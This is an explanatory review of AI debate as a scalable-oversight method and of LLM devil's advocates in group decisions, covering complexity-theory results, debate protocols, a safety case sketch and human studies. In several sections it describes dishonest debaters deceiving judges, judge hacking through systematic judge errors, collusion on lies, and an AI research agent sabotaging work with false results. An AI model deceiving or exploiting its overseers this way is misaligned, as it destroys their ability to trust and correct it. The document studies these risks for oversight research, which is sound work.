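# AI systems that argue the minority case before a human group votes: designs, theory and evidence

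## Two proposals: AI debate for oversight and the AI devil's advocate

Researchers have proposed two uses for AI systems that argue against the conclusion people are about to reach. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Its inventors wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. An AI devil's advocate is meant to help a human group make better decisions. It joins the group's discussion and argues against the view that most members hold or are moving towards.

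*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three strangers used a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. In two of the three experimental conditions, a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) followed the conversation. When members agreed quickly and nobody objected, the model could send a message of under 75 words that named the group's favoured candidate and gave strong reasons for a rival it had picked. The members then continued talking and voted. The model saw only the candidate ratings that members typed, so it had no independent way to check whether the group was right.

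The best candidate won a unanimous vote in 15 of 46 groups without the AI and in 26 of 46 with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. But the model also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, and the experiment did not test these functions separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the objections.

### AI debate

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot perform it, by recognising a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, people may not be able to judge the result either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. *AI safety via debate*, written by Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI (2018), proposed training a second system to point out flaws and letting the first one reply, until the dispute comes down to something a person can judge. According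 to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the idea grew out of Christiano's earlier work on breaking hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

The wider problem has the name scalable oversight, which covers all methods by which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Debate is one such method. In its simplest form it is a game with five steps:

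1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive a question. One of the 2018 examples is "Should we interview Eve?", with a résumé and links to Eve's past work.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won, for instance by asking which one said "the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to win.

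Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever would defeat the other's answer. Whether this favours the truth depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They think the claim has to be tested in each setting, but they support it with a formal argument from complexity theory and one small experiment. In the experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal a total of six pixels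 to a judge program that could not see the rest. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels after each had committed to a digit.

In this original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The debates are also a form of training. Once a system has learned to give answers that survive attack, the user can stop at step 2 and read the answer without hearing a debate, which is very different from having an AI speak up in a committee meeting.

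Experimenters have usually changed the first feature. They assign the true answer to one debater and a false one to the other, because they want to measure how often the judge finds the truth. The judge can be a person, a group or an AI model weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison called consultancy to test whether the opponent makes any difference. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can question this consultant but hears no opposing side. The questions were about short stories that the experts had read and the judge had not. The consultant was allowed twice as much text as each debater, so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument as a round of debate.

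Consultancy is meant to represent a bad case. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their outputs, and if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the model learns to sound right. A consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time shows how badly a judge could fare with such a model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes open consultancy, in which the expert picks the answer it will defend. This difference affects how to interpret results, because a competent expert with a free choice should be right more than half the time, so a judge who simply agrees with it would score well.

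Debate still has some of the dangers seen in consultancy. People judge arguments partly by what they already believe, and a capable system could learn to exploit this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the term judge hacking for when a system wins approval through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

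*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, shows most clearly what safety researchers hope to get from debate. It outlines an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate. The argument then depends on four conditions: the agent has become good at debating, debating well implies being mostly honest, the agent's honesty does not decline much once it is in use, and its workplace can tolerate some errors. The paper is about whether people can trust the AI and does not address committee votes.

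### The AI devil's advocate

The devil's advocate was originally an official of the Catholic Church who argued against making a candidate a saint. Other groups borrowed the role to guard against agreeing too soon, and most of the research on it comes from social psychology.

Part of that research concerns conformity, the tendency to adjust one's stated judgements to match those of others. Solomon Asch studied it in the 1950s by asking people to match the length of a line after accomplices of the experimenter had called out a wrong answer. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants, each seated among five accomplices. Participants answered incorrectly 33% of the time in the standard version and 25% of the time when correct answers earned money. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed. Most answers therefore did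 not follow the group, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes the same of Asch's own data, in which about 68% of responses on the critical trials were independent. A designer should expect only some members to conform.

People who give way may only be complying, which means agreeing aloud while disagreeing in private. They are more likely to comply when the others have power over them. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created this power imbalance by forming groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. They call the junior the minority only because that member's opinion is outnumbered, not because of race, gender or any other demographic trait, and the word has the same sense here.

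Groupthink, the better-known term, describes a group whose wish for agreement overrides its critical examination of the options. Janis, in *Groupthink*, started with the question President Kennedy asked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, "How could we have been so stupid?", and observed that the advisers involved were not stupid at all. Janis recommended several remedies, including at least one devil's advocate at every meeting. The concept has weaker standing than its fame suggests. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, complains that textbooks and the press present the theory as established fact and invoke it for everything from the Salem witch trials to the invasion of Iraq.

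Groups can also go wrong with no social pressure at all, simply because each member knows different things. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile, a task in which the best option shows only when members combine facts that each holds alone. The hiring task of Córdova and colleagues is an example, and it is small enough to check by hand. Each candidate has ratings on ten attributes, and the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members see four of the attributes. Each member also sees two that the others do not. The exceptional ratings fall like this:

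| Who can see the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Member 3 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole group, combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the right choice, but only Member 1, who sees three exceptional ratings for A, prefers A at the start. Member 2 sees one exceptional rating for A, three for B and two for C, and so prefers B. Member 3 sees two for A, one for B and three for C, and so prefers C. If the group discusses only what everybody already knows, C comes out ahead. If Members 2 and 3 share everything they know while Member 1 stays silent, B and C tie at three and A has only two.

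In a harsher version, nobody favors the right choice. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which applicant A has six good points and three bad ones, and applicant B has the reverse. All three judges know A's three bad points and B's three good ones. Each judge also knows two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones that the other judges don't. So every judge sees two good points and three bad ones for A, sees three good and two bad for B, and votes for B, the worse applicant. The vote is unanimous, so there is no minority to protect or encourage. An objector here has to direct the judges to facts they know but have not mentioned.

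Groups are poor at this without help. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

Human devil's advocates have a mixed record, partly because their dissent is contrived. They object because they were assigned to, whereas authentic dissenters believe what they say. They may also worry about their standing in the group. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the role to a language model, which can press an unpopular case without putting any member's standing at risk. The paper describes this as a first attempt to bring an LLM devil's advocate into group decisions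 made with AI advice. Groups in the study predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using a forecast from a separate AI model, and the devil's advocate challenged either the majority's opinion or that forecast. The LLM's dissent is still contrived, because it argues as instructed.

### How the two compare

| | AI debate | AI devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| What people are checking | An AI system's answer | A group's emerging consensus, the option it is visibly moving towards before it votes |
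| Who argues | Two AI systems, against each other | One AI system, against most of the group |
| Who decides | A judge outside the argument, usually one person or a weaker AI model | The members, who have been arguing themselves |
| Is there a correct answer? | Yes in most experiments | In hidden-profile tasks, yes; in many real decisions, no |
| What counts as success | The judge picks the true answer, or training makes the AI honest | A correct decision, a satisfied group, or members who feel safe to disagree |

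The last two rows cause the most trouble in practice. Debate researchers mostly use questions with known answers because they need to score the judge. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected in Quanta Magazine that the results may not extend to questions whose answers are grey or need nuance. Groups often face such questions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided real money among charities, and there was no correct division. The researchers tested instead whether an LLM facilitator improved consensus, and found no significant effect.

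Studies of the AI devil's advocate also differ in what they measure. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) assessed psychological safety and satisfaction, and Lee and colleagues added engagement and mental workload. A group can improve on all of these and still choose badly. When a correct answer exists, studies need to report how often a challenge turns a wrong majority right (the correction rate) and how often it turns a right majority wrong (the overturning rate). The AI in the hiring experiment was instructed to attack whichever candidate the group favoured, including A.

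No standard proposal combines the two lines of work. Among debate studies, the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues come closest. They note that earlier debate experiments used one judge at a time, and they had panels of three to seven judges read an AI debate and then vote or deliberate. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one. But the debaters in the 2026 experiments argued for assigned statements without knowing what the judges believed beforehand, and neither was responding to a majority. Among devil's advocate studies, Chiang and colleagues come close to debate for oversight when they set a devil's advocate against an AI model's forecast, because the group is then checking an AI's answer. However, the group hears only one AI arguing, with no opponent to defend the forecast.

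Results on one proposal therefore do not automatically carry over to the other. The finding that judges do better with debate than with consultancy does not by itself support adding an AI objector to a committee, because a lone AI that argues for whichever option the group has neglected, right or wrong, resembles the consultant more than a pair of debaters. It differs from the consultant in that its listeners may know things it does not and can answer back. Whether they do answer depends on the same pressure to stay silent that led people to want a devil's advocate.

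## Why opposing arguments should expose errors, and where the theory stops

An opponent has a reason to look for mistakes that a lone AI advocate would not point out. Theorists have tried to use game theory and complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how much this helps. They have proved that debate can give a judge correct answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability, but every proof depends on assumptions about the debaters, the question and the judge. All of this work is about AI debate, not the AI devil's advocate.

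### Debate as a constant-sum game

The judge in a debate names one winner, so the debaters' chances of winning always add up to one. This makes the debate a constant-sum game, or zero-sum if a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and neither debater can gain by helping the other. Irving and colleagues warn against relaxing this rule by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, so the pair could collude on lies that fit together.

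The debaters are rewarded only when the judge picks them, so they have a reason to be honest only if honesty helps them win. Suppose that an honest debater beats a lying one 70% of the time, and that two debaters of the same kind each win half the time. Being honest instead of lying then raises a debater's chance of winning from 30% to 50% against an honest opponent, and from 50% to 70% against a liar. Since honesty is the better choice whatever the opponent does, the game's only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) is for both debaters to be honest.

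Now suppose the judge has a weakness that lets liars beat honest opponents 60% of the time. Lying becomes the better choice in both cases, so the same rules reward both debaters for deceiving the judge. The 2018 proposal's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, amounts to saying that an honest debater will beat a liar more than half the time.

Irving and colleagues' proofs concern perfect players. They hoped that training would find the honest equilibrium and stay there, but they did not prove it. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that they mention the zero-sum game only briefly and do not formalise or analyse it.

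### Narrowing a false total to one item

Lying may be harder than refuting a lie because a false claim about something large implies a false claim about some part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes in a range too large for the judge to count. In a smaller example, one debater, Alice, claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. At each turn, Alice must give a count for each half of the disputed range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses which half to dispute next.

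| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 57 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 | | |

Alice ends up claiming that 57 is prime. The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge has checked six small additions and one number. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves had to add up to the total, so at least one of them was wrong at every step. If her total and counts had all been correct, Bob would have had no false claim to choose.

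Doubling the range adds only one turn, so about 20 turns are enough for a million numbers. The debate is short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this with the game of Go, where a novice who cannot judge any single move can still see who won by counting the score at the end.

### What a judge with little time can decide

To find out how far this method reaches, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They then asked which questions the program could settle with different kinds of help:

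- **No help.** The judge can settle the problems in the class P, which a program can solve in polynomial time.
- **One AI system proposes a solution.** The judge only has to check it, as with a completed sudoku. This gives the class NP.
- **A second AI system may reply once.** The judge can now settle questions of the form "Is there a proposal that survives every possible reply?"
- **The two alternate for many turns.** If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

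"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the correct answer. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...", which is a debate. PSPACE includes counting the primes in an exponentially large range and playing turn-limited Go perfectly.

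The theorem assumes a good deal:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss the best move.
- The question has a definite yes-or-no answer.
- The judge makes no mistakes, and the theorist may choose a judge to suit the problem.

In practice, debate also needs evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss whose result nobody ever reveals, which debate cannot settle. They call their PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Human judges also may not match the judge that the theorem assumes. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some level of judging ability, but they leave open whether people reach it.

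People's time is also limited, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide correctly no matter what the dishonest debater does. Their main theorem is that the problems with a Debate Query Complexity of O(log n), where n is the length of the input in bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means "at most proportional to the logarithm of n". The "/poly" means that the judge may also use extra information that depends only on n and whose length is polynomial in n.

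The theorem relies on cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do, and Bob points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which of the s steps Bob means and three more to check it, so any function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute has a Debate Query Complexity of at most log₂ s + 3. A function that depends on all n bits of its input has a Debate Query Complexity of at least log₂ n.

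Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a function that uses all of a million-bit input requires at least around 20 queries. For a function that needs a circuit of a trillion gates, the upper bound is 43 queries, which is still tiny. But the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a bit. The transcript can also be very long.

### Obfuscated arguments

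To choose the right half in the prime count, Bob had to know the true count in each half. A real AI system has limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors, and the RSA encryption system relies on this. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller candidate factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that Alice is wrong about at least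 one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which one. Alice can make her argument without knowing which one either.

If Alice splits the claim into q parts at each turn, only one part is false, and Bob guesses which one, he has a 1 in q^d chance of still following the error after d turns. With ten parts and six turns, that is one in a million. Better judges would not solve this problem, because the judge has made no mistake.

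### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one remedy. Alice must write out the whole argument in small steps, which leaves nothing for later turns to uncover. Bob goes through it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

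The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers whatever question it receives. Its first assumption is that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Under that assumption, the paper proves that a debate with cross-examination can always correctly decide any problem that a step-by-step procedure can decide in time T with questions of length l to human judgement. The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and consults human judgement O(1) times, a fixed number however long the argument is. The honest side wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Cross-examination here also allows each side to question separate copies of a debater that cannot confer, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

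People do not always agree, so the paper extends the result to an oracle that answers with some probability. In its example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise, Bob wins.

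This version requires that small changes in opinion have a limited effect on the procedure's result. If the chance of a "yes" on every human question shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" must shift by less than K times that amount. The theorem gives a debate in which the honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time, the judge needs O(K² + l log T) time, and the judge consults human judgement O(K²) times. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens that gap. The authors also checked this theorem with the proof assistant Lean. Similar bounds hold when the AI system devises its own solution and argues for it, provided people could verify the argument step by step.

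That proviso makes the method demanding, because Alice must actually write the complete argument, and a person with enough patience must be able to check it. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about certain questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol goes back to narrowing the dispute turn by turn, but it no longer asks Bob to find the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

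1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim to pursue and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 on that sub-claim until it is small enough for a person to check.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she names the wrong direction. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. The rules also require comparing Bob's new probabilities with the earlier ones along the way, so he cannot change position unnoticed.

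Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the argument fails and still call each sub-claim 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so hiding an error where nobody can find it no longer gives an advantage.

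The guarantee depends on how fragile Alice's argument is. A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The majority flips only if a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so ρ is as large as the number of steps.

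The main theorem has two parts. In both, q is the number of sub-claims at each turn, d is the number of levels in the breakdown, and n is the length of the question.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can answer every sub-claim on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that the breakdown is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then Alice has a strategy that, on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.
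- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's and any margin η, Bob has a strategy that holds Alice's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. Bob needs a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's own strategy at each gate.

A second theorem describes what training should produce. It concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best response to it. If the sub-claims are answerable and the breakdown is ρ-stable, each with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1), then Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium with an approximation error below ε/ρ^(d+1).

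Some true answers lose under these rules because the only argument Alice can find for them is too delicate. The paper treats this failure as acceptable because the protocol rejects the argument without endorsing a false one. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing Bob needs the true answers, so training would have to find Bob some other way.

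The original 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. A correction published in July 2026 fixed the error, and the statements above follow the corrected version.

### A protocol that cannot be much improved

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which shares three authors with that correction, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ above. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

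Suppose Alice says a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 papers on it support it. If she claims that 66 papers support the method but most do not, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and checking one at random would expose a false claim about a quarter of the time. If she claims the support of only 50 papers, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore do not allow Alice to rely on so narrow a margin. Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false, but he does need to understand how the claims support the conclusion.

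Li and colleagues prove three things:

- An honest Alice always wins if Alice can find a breakdown with sensitivity of at most ρ at every level and can answer every sub-claim in it.
- If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever strategy Alice uses.
- If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, then for any checker that puts m questions to human judgement there is another set of human judgements that reverses the correct answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A reliable checker therefore needs a number of questions at least proportional to ρ^d.

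With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 190 runs catch it with 95% probability. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take 970,299 checks. This protocol is stronger than its predecessor in two ways: the guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

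The third result is why the protocol is called instance-optimal. No other protocol can do substantially better on a given breakdown if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. Further progress would require knowing more about how people judge. The proofs also treat the final human answer as the truth, so their guarantees don't hold when people are wrong.

### What else must hold before debate makes an AI system safe

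A good set of rules is only one part of the argument that an AI system is safe. In their 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute identified three main assumptions besides a workplace that can tolerate some errors.

The first assumption concerns exploration. An AI system in training might avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. A developer needs evidence that this is not happening, and according to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get it robustly. The next assumption is that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate for this, which was then unpublished and later had to be corrected. The sketch gives no evidence that the relevant arguments would be stable.

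The remaining assumption is that the human input is good. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over many training debates, but mistakes that always point the same way would allow judge hacking. In their plan, an AI model imitates the human judges and decides most debates, so both the people and the model must be free of systematic errors. They suggest testing people on questions with known answers, such as mathematics questions, but note that good results there may not carry over to other subjects. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

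They also name ways the reasoning itself could fail. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, comes from long experience and may be impossible to defend step by step. A debater could also use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim would not notice. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis.

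### Judges who make the same mistake

In the prime-counting example, a predictable error by the judge can decide the debate. Many people think that 57 is a prime. If the judge is one of them, Alice can hide the extra prime there and win. A judge who is right about 99% of numbers can therefore be fooled in more than 1% of debates, because a capable liar will steer the debate towards the numbers the judge gets wrong.

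Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a theoretical paper. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They also consider it crucial that a jury withstand the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not only do well on average.

If each judge is right 60% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. But on a claim that misleads most people, each judge might be right only 40% of the time, and a majority vote of seven would then be right only 29% of the time. More judges help only if a debater cannot find one argument that fools most of them. Voudouris and colleagues therefore predict that larger juries will not help when the members share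 a bias.

Their paper left open how juries should weigh confidence, how diverse they should be, whether members should talk before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues ran trials on all four questions. In panels of AI judges built from a single model, outnumbered members were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the theory's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result is weak evidence against debate itself, because these judges were talking among themselves and nobody had rewarded them for finding flaws.

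### What carries over to a group that votes

The theory fits a voting group most closely when two AI systems debate a factual question and the members listen as a jury. It fits an AI devil's advocate much less closely, because it depends on a checkable answer and two able opponents.

Some group decisions have checkable parts. In the hiring experiment described earlier, members could settle a dispute about a candidate's ratings by looking at them. Narrowing can help when an objection comes down to such a fact, but a disagreement about values may never come down to one. Buhl and colleagues excluded value judgements from their safety case for AI research, but most boards and committees cannot leave them out of their decisions. A board can check whether a supplier delivered late three times last year, but it cannot use records to settle how much punctuality should count against price.

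The lack of an able opponent is harder to overcome. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. A human majority facing a fluent AI system may be in the weaker position. Its members are not rewarded for finding a flaw, and they have already taken a side in the dispute they are judging. With a good judge, a system in debate training that kept defending false answers would lose often enough to change, but an AI devil's advocate with a fixed instruction to dissent is under no such pressure.

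A designer can supply some of what is missing by having a second AI system of equal strength defend the emerging consensus, and by having both systems break their arguments into claims that members can verify. Members could also adapt the lottery in the October 2026 protocol into a check that takes little effort, although the proof does not cover groups of this kind. If an AI system gives ten reasons of equal weight, members can draw a few at random and look them up. When four of the ten are false, three checks will find at least one 83% of the time. When only one is false but the case depends on it, three checks will miss it 70% of the time, so members should first ask whether the conclusion depends on any single reason.

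## Choosing what the AI argues against and whose objection it voices

The theory of debate gives little guidance on a lone AI objector, but researchers have studied people as devil's advocates for decades. Their experiments, and the few that gave a language model that role, help designers decide what the AI should argue against and whether it should voice its own objections or those of a member who hesitates to speak. None of this evidence concerns AI debate.

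### Human devil's advocates

Management researchers have mostly compared ways of running business strategy meetings. In a consensus meeting, members talk until they agree. Under devil's advocacy, someone criticises the favoured plan. Under dialectical inquiry, someone also proposes and argues for a rival plan. Some experiments add an expert condition, in which the group receives a recommendation that nobody challenges.

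Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved group performance over the expert approach. Earlier studies had also found that both techniques led to better strategic decisions than consensus. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either technique produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than that average, but consensus groups did not.

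Outperforming the average member is an easy standard to meet, because a group can do it by listening to its best member. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes a 1989 experiment in which groups of five students forecast sales at a campus shop. Listing reasons why sales might be higher or lower than the members' average forecast reduced the group's error by 1.3%, and plain discussion reduced it by 0.8%. Letting the group pick one member to decide reduced it by 7.5%, and the best members' own forecasts beat the average by 11.6%. The experiment used few groups and a narrow task, but the results suggest that finding out who knows most may sometimes help a group more than an objector does.

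Criticism may also work better when it comes with an alternative. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier experiments. Collins considers the evidence on devil's advocacy mixed and heavily dependent on context, and notes that less of it comes from real organisations than from laboratories.

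### Why an assigned objection may fail

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes two experiments on whether it matters if an objector means what they say.

In one experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for "pain and suffering" in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant started below $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three people were pre-written. Two of these people always agreed with the participant, while the third either agreed or argued for high compensation. When the third person dissented, they appeared either to be giving a sincere opinion or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, and they made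 the same arguments in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held, apparently having used the exercise to convince themselves they were right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew that she believed her own arguments. An accomplice typed the same script in every group over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. In one condition, she was a member who disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and her real opinion was unknown, opposed to her role or in line with it. Participants then proposed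 as many solutions as they could. The member who disagreed without being asked to led them to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocates made no significant difference, even when the group knew that the advocate believed her arguments.

Nemeth's explanation is that a role-player shows no courage, and that listeners engage less with someone whose mind they cannot change. However, the experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached the right decision, and the compensation case had no right answer. The magazine article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the devil's advocates had no effect or one too small to detect.

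*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member had favoured a different option from the other two. The researchers also varied whether groups used devil's advocacy. Genuine disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing a bias towards seeking information that supported the option the group already preferred, and the members' confidence helped to explain this result.

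These findings are compatible with the management studies, because a devil's advocate can be better than no challenge and still help less than a colleague who really disagrees. So before adding an AI objector, it makes sense to find out whether someone in the group already disagrees but hasn't said so.

### Is an AI's objection contrived?

An AI devil's advocate offers contrived dissent, but it has no standing in the group to lose. Chiang and colleagues hoped that it would also argue less half-heartedly than a person who does not believe the assigned view.

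Both advantages concern the speaker, but Nemeth's experiments point to a problem with how listeners respond. The devil's advocate used exactly the same words as the sincere dissenter but did not have the same effect. Better arguments from a language model would not remove that difference. In some ways an AI is worse placed than a human role-player, because it risks nothing by objecting, and if it is instructed to keep opposing the group, no reply will change its position.

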